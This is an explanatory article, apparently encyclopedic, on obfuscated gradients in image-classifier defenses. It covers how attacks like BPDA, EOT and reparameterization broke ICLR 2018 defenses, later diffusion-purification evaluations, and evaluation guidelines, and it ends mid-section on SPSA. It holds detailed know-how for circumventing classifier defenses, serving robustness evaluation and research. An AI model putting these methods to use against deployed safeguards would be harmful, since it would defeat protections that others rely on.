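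In slides for their 2018 conference talk, the three researchers asked whether obfuscated gradients were "just gradient masking". Their short answer was no, because otherwise seven of nine ICLR defenses would not have relied on them. They seem to have assumed that designers already knew how to avoid the familiar kind of gradient masking. The answer fits poorly with their paper, which defines obfuscated gradients as a kind of gradient masking.

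### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. Rounding and JPEG compression shatter gradients because their output stays constant over small ranges of the input and then jumps. The slope is zero on the flat stretches and does not exist at the jumps. Numerical errors can also shatter a gradient, and so can a smooth operation if following its slope does not lead to a higher loss overall.

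Many defenses of this kind place a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary trained classifier f, so the defended model computes f(g(x)) for an image x. By the chain rule, its gradient is the slope of g at x multiplied by the slope of f at g(x). If the slope of g is zero, the whole gradient is zero, even when an attacker could use the slope of f to find exactly what to change.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Its simplest form exploits the fact that a preprocessor has to leave the picture recognizable, so that g(x) ≈ x. A function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1, and the attacker uses this in place of the real slope of g. At an image x̂, the approximation is

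∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the current image through the real preprocessor, and the result through the classifier.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the processed image.
3. Apply that gradient to the unprocessed image, as if the preprocessor were not there.

This special case amounts to the "straight-through estimator", which researchers already used to train networks with hard thresholds. It has since become routine in software for testing defenses. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* module uses it by default to estimate gradients for any preprocessing defense.

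The general form of BPDA can handle any layer fⁱ that has no useful gradient, wherever it is in the network. The attacker chooses a differentiable function g with g(x) ≈ fⁱ(x), runs fⁱ on the forward pass, and uses the gradient of g on the backward pass.

BPDA uses g only on the backward pass. The forward pass runs the real defense, which shows whether the current image fools it and sets the values at which the attack measures the slopes of all the later layers. If the forward pass also used g, the attack would optimize the image against a different model, and the real defense might still classify that image correctly. Athalye and colleagues tried this simpler method, and it failed completely against one ICLR defense and was many times less effective than BPDA against another.

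Because the gradients are approximate, no single step points in exactly the right direction, and the attack often needs more steps than it would with true gradients. The errors tend to average out over many steps, as long as the stand-in resembles the real function.

### Thermometer encoding, worked through

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018), one of the nine defenses, changed the format of the pixel values given to a network. Goodfellow, a coauthor, had argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly, and the encoding was meant to break that linearity.

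It replaces each color value, on the scale from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the column of a thermometer. With l levels, digit k is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.68 does not change the code, so the network receives the same input, the loss stays the same, and the true gradient is zero. The gradient is zero at every value except the thresholds, where the code jumps and the gradient is undefined.

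An attacker can still change the code. Under an L∞ bound of 0.031, a value of 0.68 can rise to 0.711, which changes the code to 1111111000. If color values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, more than half would be close enough to a threshold to cross it. But when the gradient is zero, PGD cannot use it to determine which values to change or in which direction.

The simplest form of BPDA does not apply here, because the encoding turns one number into ten and so cannot resemble its input. Athalye and colleagues used a ramp as the stand-in for each digit:

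τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66, the ten ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The first six have a slope of 1, and the last four are flat.

The paper states that rounding each ramp down (the floor function) gives back the real digit. This is a slip, since all ten numbers above are below 1 and would round down to 0. Rounding up gives the right result:

τ(x)ₖ = ⌈ τ̂(x)ₖ ⌉

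Rounding up the ten numbers gives 1111110000. The slip doesn't affect the attack as the paper describes it, because BPDA uses the real encoding on the forward pass and only the slope of the ramp on the backward pass.

Suppose a color value is 0.68, and the slopes of the loss with respect to its first six digits are 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. The attack backpropagates through the ramps, because the real encoding would multiply each of these slopes by zero. The ramps multiply them by 1, and they add up to 0.7. The total is positive, so PGD raises the color value. If the total stays positive, steps of 0.01 take the value to 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. The first two steps leave the code unchanged, and the third switches on the seventh digit.

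The total of 0.7 leaves out the seventh digit because its ramp is still flat at 0.68. If that digit adds a slope of −0.9 once it switches on, the total becomes −0.2 and the next step moves the value back down. Errors like this are one reason BPDA can need many steps.

Buckman and colleagues could not run gradient descent directly on thermometer-encoded values, so they built their own attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), to search over the discrete codes. On CIFAR-10, at a bound of 0.031, a thermometer-encoded network without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA but 0% under the BPDA attack of Athalye and colleagues. Even at about half that bound, BPDA reduced accuracy to 1%, so the encoding alone gave no measurable benefit over an ordinary network.

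Buckman and colleagues' main claim was that combining the encoding with adversarial training raised the best known CIFAR-10 accuracy under white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced an accuracy of about 80% with LS-PGA, then lowered it to 30% with BPDA (20% in one version of their paper). In the same study, adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

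### Why training against a weak attack backfired

The result follows from the way adversarial training works. In the form that Mądry and his co-authors gave it, training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change δ to an image, and E is the average over the training data. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training runs an attack and uses the worst change the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues used PGD on ordinary pixels. The encoded networks were trained with LS-PGA instead.

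Training lowers the loss only on the images that the attack produces. Suppose ten different changes to a photograph would each make the network misclassify it, but LS-PGA can find only three. Training makes the network resist those three but may not fix the other seven. A test with LS-PGA then finds no successful change and counts the photograph as correctly classified under attack, even though a stronger attack could still succeed with any of the other seven.

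The 80% therefore measured how well the network handled the attack used in its training. Athalye and colleagues also explain the drop this way, saying that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not adapt to a stronger one. The 2017 detectors that had learned to recognize images from a single attack had a similar weakness.

The three researchers also say in the slides that they had "not usually" tried combining the broken defenses with adversarial training, and that in some cases the combination was worse than adversarial training alone.

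### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defenses make random choices when they classify an image, such as resizing it by a random amount or switching off random units in the network. The gradient then differs from run to run, so the gradient from one run can be a poor guide to what the defense will do on the next.

Suppose the slope for one pixel is +1.1 in half the runs and −0.9 in the other half. The average is +0.1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value. But PGD uses only the sign of the slope, which in a single run is equally likely to be positive or negative. Over many steps, the pixel's value moves up and down without making progress.

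Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, averages the slopes before taking the sign. If t is a random transformation drawn from the defense's distribution T, the attacker works on the average loss over T, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ L(t(x), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(t(x), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x), y)

The sum runs over k transformations t₁, …, tₖ. The attacker draws new ones at every step, because an image tuned to a fixed few may fool the classifier only under those. In the example above, an average over 10 runs has the right sign 62% of the time, and an average over 100 runs 82%. A small advantage at each step is enough, because it accumulates over hundreds of steps.

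The white-box threat model allows all this because an attacker who knows the probabilities of the random choices can simulate them. Carlini and Wagner used the same idea in 2017 against the dropout detector.

EOT came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) wanted to make objects that would fool a classifier from many angles, so their random transformations were changes of viewpoint, lighting and camera noise. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times. An ImageNet classifier labeled it a rifle, the target they had picked at random, in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object.

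### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterization

A third group of defenses runs a long computation before classifying the image. A typical defense in this group searches step by step for a clean-looking image close to the input and classifies that image instead. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so computing gradients through the whole loop is like computing them through an extremely deep network.

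The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps. If each of 100 steps has a slope of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and the gradient has practically vanished. If each slope is 1.1, the product is about 13,800. An attacker can learn little from either gradient about which pixels to change.

Reparameterization avoids the loop altogether. Let g be the cleaning procedure and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the procedure leaves alone:

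g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z instead of pixels. For these images the defended model computes f(g(h(z))), which equals f(h(z)). This expression doesn't contain the loop, so its gradient is easy to compute. For example, if the defense replaces each input with the closest image that some generative model can produce, h can be that generative model. The attacker still has to keep h(z) within the permitted distance of the original image.

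The method depends on g leaving those images unchanged, which a practical cleaning procedure may not do. Athalye and colleagues had this problem with Defense-GAN, one of two ICLR defenses in the group. They found adversarial examples among the images its generative model could produce, but the defense's imperfect search did not preserve them. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. They also used BPDA against the other defense, PixelDefend, with the identity function approximating the whole loop.

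### Five warning signs

A masked gradient causes no error message. The attack program runs to the end and reports a low success rate, just as it would on a robust model. Athalye and colleagues therefore listed five kinds of behavior that should make a tester suspicious:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative white-box attack can do everything a one-step attack does and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss.
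2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, and has the gradients besides. If the extra information makes the attack worse, it is probably misleading.
3. Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success. With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn any image into a picture of something else, so every classifier should have a robust accuracy of 0%. An attack that falls short is missing examples that certainly exist.
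4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, so trying even 100,000 random points should not beat a search that has a useful slope to follow.
5. A larger bound does not bring more success. Every change permitted under a small bound is also permitted under a larger one, so success should never fall as the bound grows, and a much larger bound should bring much more of it.

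The original tests of thermometer encoding showed the second sign, because an attack with full access to the encoded network did worse than one without access. The white-box attack left the network's accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a separate, adversarially trained network lowered it to 67%.

The signs of gradient masking are still useful for finding broken defenses. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a defense that a leading security conference had accepted that year, and found flaws in its evaluation that pointed to gradient masking. He traced the masking to a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, he wrote that the figures in the Sabre paper were enough to show that something was wrong.

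Each of the five signs shows that an attack has missed adversarial examples it should have found, but an attack may still miss some when none of the signs appears. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masked gradients. Other researchers nevertheless began to use the list as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), for instance, treats the opposite of some of the signs, such as iterative attacks outperforming one-step attacks, as an indication of unmasked gradients.

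Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. In its designers' own tests, the defense showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. On 100 ImageNet classes, at a bound of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with one common form of it. When they averaged the gradients over 25 random draws, as EOT prescribes, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

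Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in all 16 noisy networks they tested, across two network designs and two bounds, although in some the final gap was only one or two percentage points. The noise had hidden the gradient from ordinary PGD without triggering any of the warnings. They recommended adding an EOT attack to the checklist and cautioned that even this might not catch every case.

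*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) raises a different objection to checklists, which is that most of the tests give only a yes or a no. They cannot show how severe the masking is or what has happened to the loss around an image. The paper instead proposes numerical measures that a designer could use to track masking, much as designers use validation accuracy to track overfitting.

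## What happened to each of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues studied the papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two papers that offered proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. One of the remaining nine proposed a way to recognize adversarial examples rather than a defense.

The new attacks completely broke six of the seven defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN. Each attack stayed within the threat model set by the defense's designers, so a defense that claimed robustness to changes of up to 0.031 faced no larger changes. On ImageNet, the attacks had to make the network output a randomly chosen label, because ImageNet has many similar classes and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is not a very meaningful failure.

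| Defense | Dataset | Bound | Accuracy under the new attack | What hid the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 0% | A step function |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | L2, 0.005 per pixel | 0% | Steps without a slope, random choices |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 5% | A nearest-neighbor search |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 0% | Random choices |
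| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞, 0.031 | 0% | Random choices |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 9% | A long cleaning procedure |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2, 0.005 per pixel | 55% | A long cleaning procedure |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 47% | Nothing |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.015 | 15% | Nothing |

The rows are hard to compare because MNIST is a much easier dataset than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is much harder than either. When a defense's designers also combined it with adversarial training, the figure is for the defense alone.

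### Transforming the image first

Guo and colleagues proposed altering every image before classifying it, hoping to remove an attacker's fine adjustments. They tested three familiar operations (cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of color levels, and JPEG compression) and introduced two of their own. Total variance minimization deletes random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

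In their tests on ImageNet, the best of these kept more than 60% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Their white-box attacks failed, and they attributed much of this to the attacker not knowing the random choices, which they called "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". But an attack without a usable gradient also fails, even if the random choices don't matter.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against the random cropping, BPDA against the color reduction and JPEG, and both together against the two new methods. Every attack produced its target label, and accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest bound Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and colleagues attacked each transformation separately. For combinations, they relied on earlier work, which found that several weak defenses together are usually not much stronger than the best of them.

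Guo and colleagues replied privately that the defense might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process. That may be true, but the white-box threat model assumes an attacker who has that information.

The defense by Xie and colleagues relies on randomness alone. It resizes a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame. An image of width r fits in (332 − r)² positions, so there are 12,528 possible combinations of width and position.

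The strongest attack Xie and colleagues tried optimized each image against a small, fixed set of patterns. It left the network with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible" and wrote that it might not converge.

The original attack tuned each image to a fixed set of patterns, and the image failed to fool the network on others. EOT uses only a few new patterns at each step. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws. Even so, their attack reached the target label every time and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

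### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues were looking for a property that sets adversarial examples apart. They proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which estimates how many dimensions the data fill in the neighborhood of a point. Let r₁, …, rₖ be the distances from an image x to its k nearest neighbors in a batch of clean images, in increasing order. Then

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σ log( rᵢ / rₖ ) )⁻¹

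The LID is 1.7 if the four nearest neighbors lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 if they lie at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. In a space of many dimensions, most of the volume around a point is far from it, so its neighbors tend to be at nearly equal distances.

Ma and colleagues computed the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at each layer of a network and found it significantly larger for adversarial examples than for normal images. A simple classifier trained on these values could distinguish the two. They also tried to evade the classifier by adding a penalty on high LID to the C&W attack, but every attempt failed.

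The C&W attack does not limit the size of the change, so a success rate of 0% meant that the search had become stuck. The gradient of the LID formula accounts only for the distances to the image's current nearest neighbors. As the attack changes the image, other images become its nearest neighbors, so a step that should lower the LID may not lower it.

Athalye and colleagues did not try to repair the penalty. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on the bare classifier, as an attacker who had never heard of the detector might do. With changes of up to 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as benign, against 98% of natural ones. (The 5% in the table may include the altered images that the detector caught.)

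Ma and colleagues told the attackers that they had intended LID only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. The result matters for that purpose too, because if high-confidence adversarial examples have ordinary LID values, a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks and not a general property of adversarial examples.

### Stochastic activation pruning and a mistaken break

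*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) treats attack and defense as a zero-sum game. The best strategy in such a game is generally random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. The defense therefore switches off random units in each layer of an already trained network. It is more likely to keep units with large values, which matter most for the classification.

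If unit j in a layer has the value hⱼ, the defense gives it the probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|. It then draws r times from the layer, with replacement, and keeps every unit that comes up at least once. The chance of keeping unit j is

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

The defense sets the other units to zero and divides each surviving value by qⱼ, so that the average signal stays the same.

In a layer with 1,000 units and r = 1,000, a unit of average size has pⱼ = 0.001 and is kept 63% of the time. A unit ten times larger is almost always kept, and one ten times smaller is kept less than 10% of the time. Increasing r keeps more units, so the network behaves more like the original and is more accurate on clean images, but it is also less random.

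Dhillon and colleagues tested the defense mainly with the one-step fast gradient sign method, averaging the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues write that the defense's paper contains only single-step tests, but it also reports results for an iterative attack on one version of the defense. Dhillon and colleagues describe this attack as computationally demanding and noisy.

The 2018 attack averaged ten gradients at each step. It also had to handle exploding gradients, caused by dividing by values of qⱼ close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at a bound of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which looked like a routine success for EOT.

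In 2020, Guneet Dhillon, first author on the pruning paper, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the three attackers, published *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. It explains that the 2018 study had attacked a faulty implementation of the defense. The defense classifies an image by running it through the network several times and averaging the outputs, but the faulty implementation ran it only once.

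A single random pass is less accurate than an average, so Carlini had to set r to twice the prescribed value to bring the copy back to the reported accuracy of about 83% on clean images. In the example above, doubling r raises a typical unit's chance of survival from 63% to 86%, so the copy was much less random than the defense was supposed to be.

The 2018 attack no longer worked once r was corrected and the outputs were averaged over 100 passes. The defense kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. Even with more than 10,000 steps, the attack produced its target label for fewer than half of the images.

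Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of masked gradients. In a transfer attack, adversarial examples made on the undefended network reached their target label on the defended one 70% of the time, more often than those from the white-box attack. This makes sense because pruning adds randomness to a trained network without changing its weights, so the original weaknesses remain but are harder to find.

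They therefore changed how the attack used BPDA, running the real defense, with units dropping out, on the forward pass and computing gradients as if there were no pruning on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at the bound of 0.031. They warn that BPDA does not fix every optimization problem, since a wrong gradient often makes an attack worse.

The 2018 conclusion that the defense fails was correct, but the evidence for it was faulty, and a reader who trusted the published attack would have been wrong about why the defense failed. An adversarial example proves only that the model it fools is vulnerable, not that another model meant to be identical is vulnerable too. A faulty copy of a defense makes the attack look more effective than it is, just as a weak attack makes the defense look more robust than it is.

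Dhillon and Carlini say the need for a different value of r should have exposed the mistake at the time. They found it only because both teams had released their code. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, complete source code was available for four of the nine defenses, so similar mistakes were possible in some of the other tests. Carlini and Wagner had also rebuilt seven of the ten detection methods in their 2017 study. Anyone with the original model can check a published break by running the altered images through that model.

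### Why two defenses kept their claims

Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at a bound of 0.031, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples for about half of the images, but this did not contradict any claim made for the defense.

Mądry and colleagues' method changes only a network's weights. It adds no rounding, random choice or cleaning procedure that would block the gradient, so PGD can follow the true slope of the loss. Training also used PGD, which was close to the strongest attack then available, so the network had already learned to resist changes much like those in the test. The thermometer-encoded network, by contrast, had trained against a weaker attack. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the tests that might have revealed obfuscated gradients.

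Athalye and colleagues cautioned that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that a network trained only against L∞ changes gains limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

The claims made for cascade adversarial training, from Na and colleagues, also held up, but for a less flattering reason. The method trains one network, makes adversarial examples on it with an iterative attack, and adds them to the training data for another network. While training the second network, it generates more examples with a one-step attack to save time. It also trains that network to produce similar logits for a clean image and its altered version.

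Na and colleagues had tested their defense with the C&W attack and reported about 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015. Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at that bound. The defense was weak, but their claim held up because their test was sound.

### Adversarial training since 2018

Adversarial training still produces the best CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) in first place. That model keeps about 74% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. RobustBench lists the fifth-place model, from 2023, at 70.69%.

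The record for accuracy under attack has risen from just under 50% to about 74% since 2018, so an attacker can still fool the best model on roughly a quarter of the test images. These figures apply only to small pictures in ten classes and to changes of at most 3% of the color range.

Training a model for robustness also lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared a set of robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones. The robust models classified 82% to 94% of clean images correctly, against 99.44% for the undefended reference model. The gap was still substantial between networks of the same design.

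Adversarial training does not rule out masked gradients either. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites 2025 work on TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, which found that some training settings mask gradients and inflate the robustness score. Testers have to check adversarially trained models for signs of masking too.

### PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and the idea of purification

The remaining two ICLR defenses were designed to undo an attack before the image reached the classifier. Researchers now call this approach adversarial purification, and it remained in use after these two defenses fell out of use. It is appealing because one purifier can protect any existing classifier without retraining it.

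PixelDefend, from Song and colleagues, is based on their argument that adversarial examples mostly lie in regions of low probability. It searches, pixel by pixel, for a more probable image within a small distance of the input, and classifies that image instead. It estimates how probable an image is with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it.

The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 0.031 when the defense was added to an otherwise unprotected classifier. The paper ruled out an attack on the whole system because calculating gradients through every step would take too much compute and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues avoided that calculation with BPDA, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not improve on that classifier alone.

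The attack used a newer version of PixelCNN, for which a trained model was available, rather than the exact network from the original paper. Nothing suggests that this changed the result.

Defense-GAN, from Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z) resembling the training data. To classify an image x, the defense searches for the z that makes G(z) closest to x and passes G(z) to the classifier, so the classifier only receives images that the generator can produce.

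Samangouei and colleagues attacked this system by computing gradients through the whole search. The C&W attack, with no limit on the size of the change, fooled their weakest version 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5% of the time. Such low rates for an unlimited attack suggested that the gradients were masked.

Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce adversarial examples. For each MNIST digit, they looked for a generator input z whose image was close to the original but which the classifier mislabeled. They always found one, with an average L2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for a classifier with no defense. Even if the defense's search for the closest generator output were perfect, it would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it.

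The real search moves the image slightly, which often spoils the attack, and even BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time (the paper's appendix also gives 50%). At least part of the defense's remaining 55% accuracy therefore comes from the imprecision of its search, and a stronger attack might lower that accuracy further.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used such a model to build a purifier called DiffPure. It adds enough noise to the input to hide the attacker's changes but not the subject of the picture, and then the model removes the noise. DiffPure combines a long chain of computations with random choices, the two difficulties that had misled testers in 2018.

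Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, trace the fall in the reported CIFAR-10 accuracy of Nie and colleagues' diffusion-based purifier. Nie and colleagues had measured 70.64%, using a standard package of attacks called AutoAttack and an estimate of the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with EOT was more effective than AutoAttack against such purifiers, and reported 46.84% using that attack with full gradients. Another team later measured 45.83%.

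*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) let the attacker know the random choices in advance, and accuracy fell to 16.8%. The paper concludes that the purifier depends on its randomness to resist attacks and does little to remove the attacker's changes.

Liu and Wei ran a similar comparison on a diffusion purifier of their own. Its accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% with EOT, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random choices. They explain that EOT helps so little because each set of random choices gives the purifier a different weak direction, and the directions for two sets have a correlation of only 0.08. EOT finds a compromise between many of these directions, which has a correlation of 0.17 with the best direction for any one set.

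The 23.7% figure shows how much protection remains when the attacker knows the random choices. It is not the defense's robust accuracy under the usual white-box threat model, which does not let the attacker know them. An undefended classifier would have close to 0% accuracy, so the purifier itself provides some protection.

Despite its name, the purifier moved attacked images further from the clean originals. Liu and Wei measured an average L2 distance of 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. With the random choices held fixed, however, the purifier moved nearby images closer together, which shrinks the attacker's changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that purifiers rarely return an image to its original state and more often smooth the changes into a consistent direction.

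### Repeated tries and wrong gradients

Randomness protects poorly against attackers who can try again, as people sending spam or banned pictures often can. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected that testers usually judged a defense by purifying each adversarial example only once. If a purified image fools the classifier 20% of the time, a single try will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 89%.

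Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, adopted this stricter count and also found mistakes in how earlier studies computed gradients. Storing every step of a diffusion model takes too much memory, so the attack programs recomputed steps as needed. In some cases rounding made the recomputed steps differ slightly from the originals, and in others the program left out part of the path from the input to the loss.

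With these faults repaired, DiffPure's accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images was 17.19% when an attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of ten tries. Kassis and colleagues also tested a modified defense that purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, and its accuracy was 39.45%. The vote measures the purifier more fairly, since almost any randomized defense fails if the attacker can try often enough.

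BPDA, which had been enough against PixelDefend, did much worse than the corrected gradients. It left accuracy at 32.81% under the ten-try count and 72.27% under the majority vote. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes this to how much a diffusion purifier changes its input. Simple filters and JPEG compression return something close to their input, so an attacker can compute gradients as if they did nothing. A diffusion purifier makes large changes even to clean images, so the same approximation gives a poor gradient.

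MimicDiffusion had the largest drop, from a reported accuracy of 92.67%. It generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide each step. Because this guidance is itself a gradient, an attacker has to take the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The original test therefore had no meaningful gradient. Kassis and colleagues computed the gradient correctly and reduced accuracy to 2.73% when the attack needed only one success in 128 tries, and to 25.78% under a majority vote.

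They also describe an attack that makes smooth changes over many neighboring pixels and leaves DiffPure with about 3% accuracy or less, even under a majority vote. The attack limits changes to the image using a perceptual measure instead of the usual bound on each pixel, so it shows a practical weakness but does not refute claims about L∞ changes of 8/255.

Papers on new purifiers still report high robust accuracy. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) uses a diffusion model's output at several noise levels to adjust the image step by step at test time. The paper reports about 88% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above the best adversarially trained model. The main attack in its evaluation used EOT but only an approximate gradient through the purifier.

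The designers also ran a more demanding attack that followed the whole procedure. It reduced the basic defense's accuracy to 71.09%, or 91 of the 128 images tested. A version that adds a learned model of typical attacks kept 87.50% accuracy. That would be remarkable if it held, but the sample was small and the designers chose the attack. MimicDiffusion's measured accuracy was even higher until another team computed the correct gradient.

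### Compression again

JPEG compression, one of the transformations that Guo and colleagues tried, has newer successors that use neural networks. Some of them fill in realistic detail where information has been lost, such as plausible leaves on a tree. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) re-tested compression as a defense on ImageNet, with attacks adapted to each compressor. They also examined the claims of an earlier paper that Räber had worked on and found its evaluation lacking.

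Under attacks with a bound of 8/255, a standard classifier behind JPEG compression had 0.24% accuracy. With two learned compressors that can vary how much realistic detail they add, its accuracy was 12.2% and 8.6% at the low setting and about 21% at the high setting. Doubling the bound reduced accuracy at the high setting to between 6% and 8%.

Räber and colleagues argue that masked gradients do not explain the difference. The learned compressors are differentiable and deterministic, and the attacks included a version of BPDA that used a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. The researchers suggest that realistic detail keeps the image within the range of images the classifier was trained on and covers up the attacker's changes.

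That evaluation is more careful than those in most of the ICLR papers. But its attacks took ten steps unless otherwise stated, compared with the 100 to 10,000 used by Athalye and colleagues. One of the two compressors was also tested only against PGD. The 21% may fall further under attacks with more steps.

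## Further breaks in 2018 and the evaluation guidelines of 2019

While Athalye, Carlini and Wagner were re-testing the ICLR defenses, a team at the AI company DeepMind was independently reaching similar conclusions. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) suspected that many defenses only exploited weaknesses in particular attacks and left the adversarial examples in place. They proposed a way to measure how misleading a test could be.

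### Obscurity

The measure compares two quantities. A model's true adversarial risk R is its average loss when every image undergoes the worst permitted change. Its measured risk R_f is the average loss when some particular attack f chooses the changes:

R = E[ max over permitted x′ of ℓ(x′, y) ]

R_f = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Obscurity to f = R − R_f

Here ℓ is the loss and f(x) is the altered image the attack produces. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, each risk is a fraction of the images. Suppose an attack fools a model on 25 of 100 images, but adversarial examples exist for 95 of them. The model's obscurity to that attack is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. If the model's designers relied on that attack, they would report a robust accuracy of 75% when the true figure is 5%.

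Any stronger attack gives a lower bound on R. If a second attack fools the model on 90 images, the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 0.65.

Uesato and colleagues argued that designers can often judge obscurity before running any experiment, by asking whether their attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them. An attack that transfers images from an undefended classifier would often miss them, because the defended model may have different weak points. The researchers picked five defenses and correctly predicted that four would be obscure to the tests originally used on them and that the fifth, adversarial training, would not.

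### An attack without gradients

To attack defenses that have no usable gradient, the team adapted a method from 1992 called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. It estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs alone. The attack minimizes J, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, which turns negative once the model misclassifies the image. Each step goes as follows:

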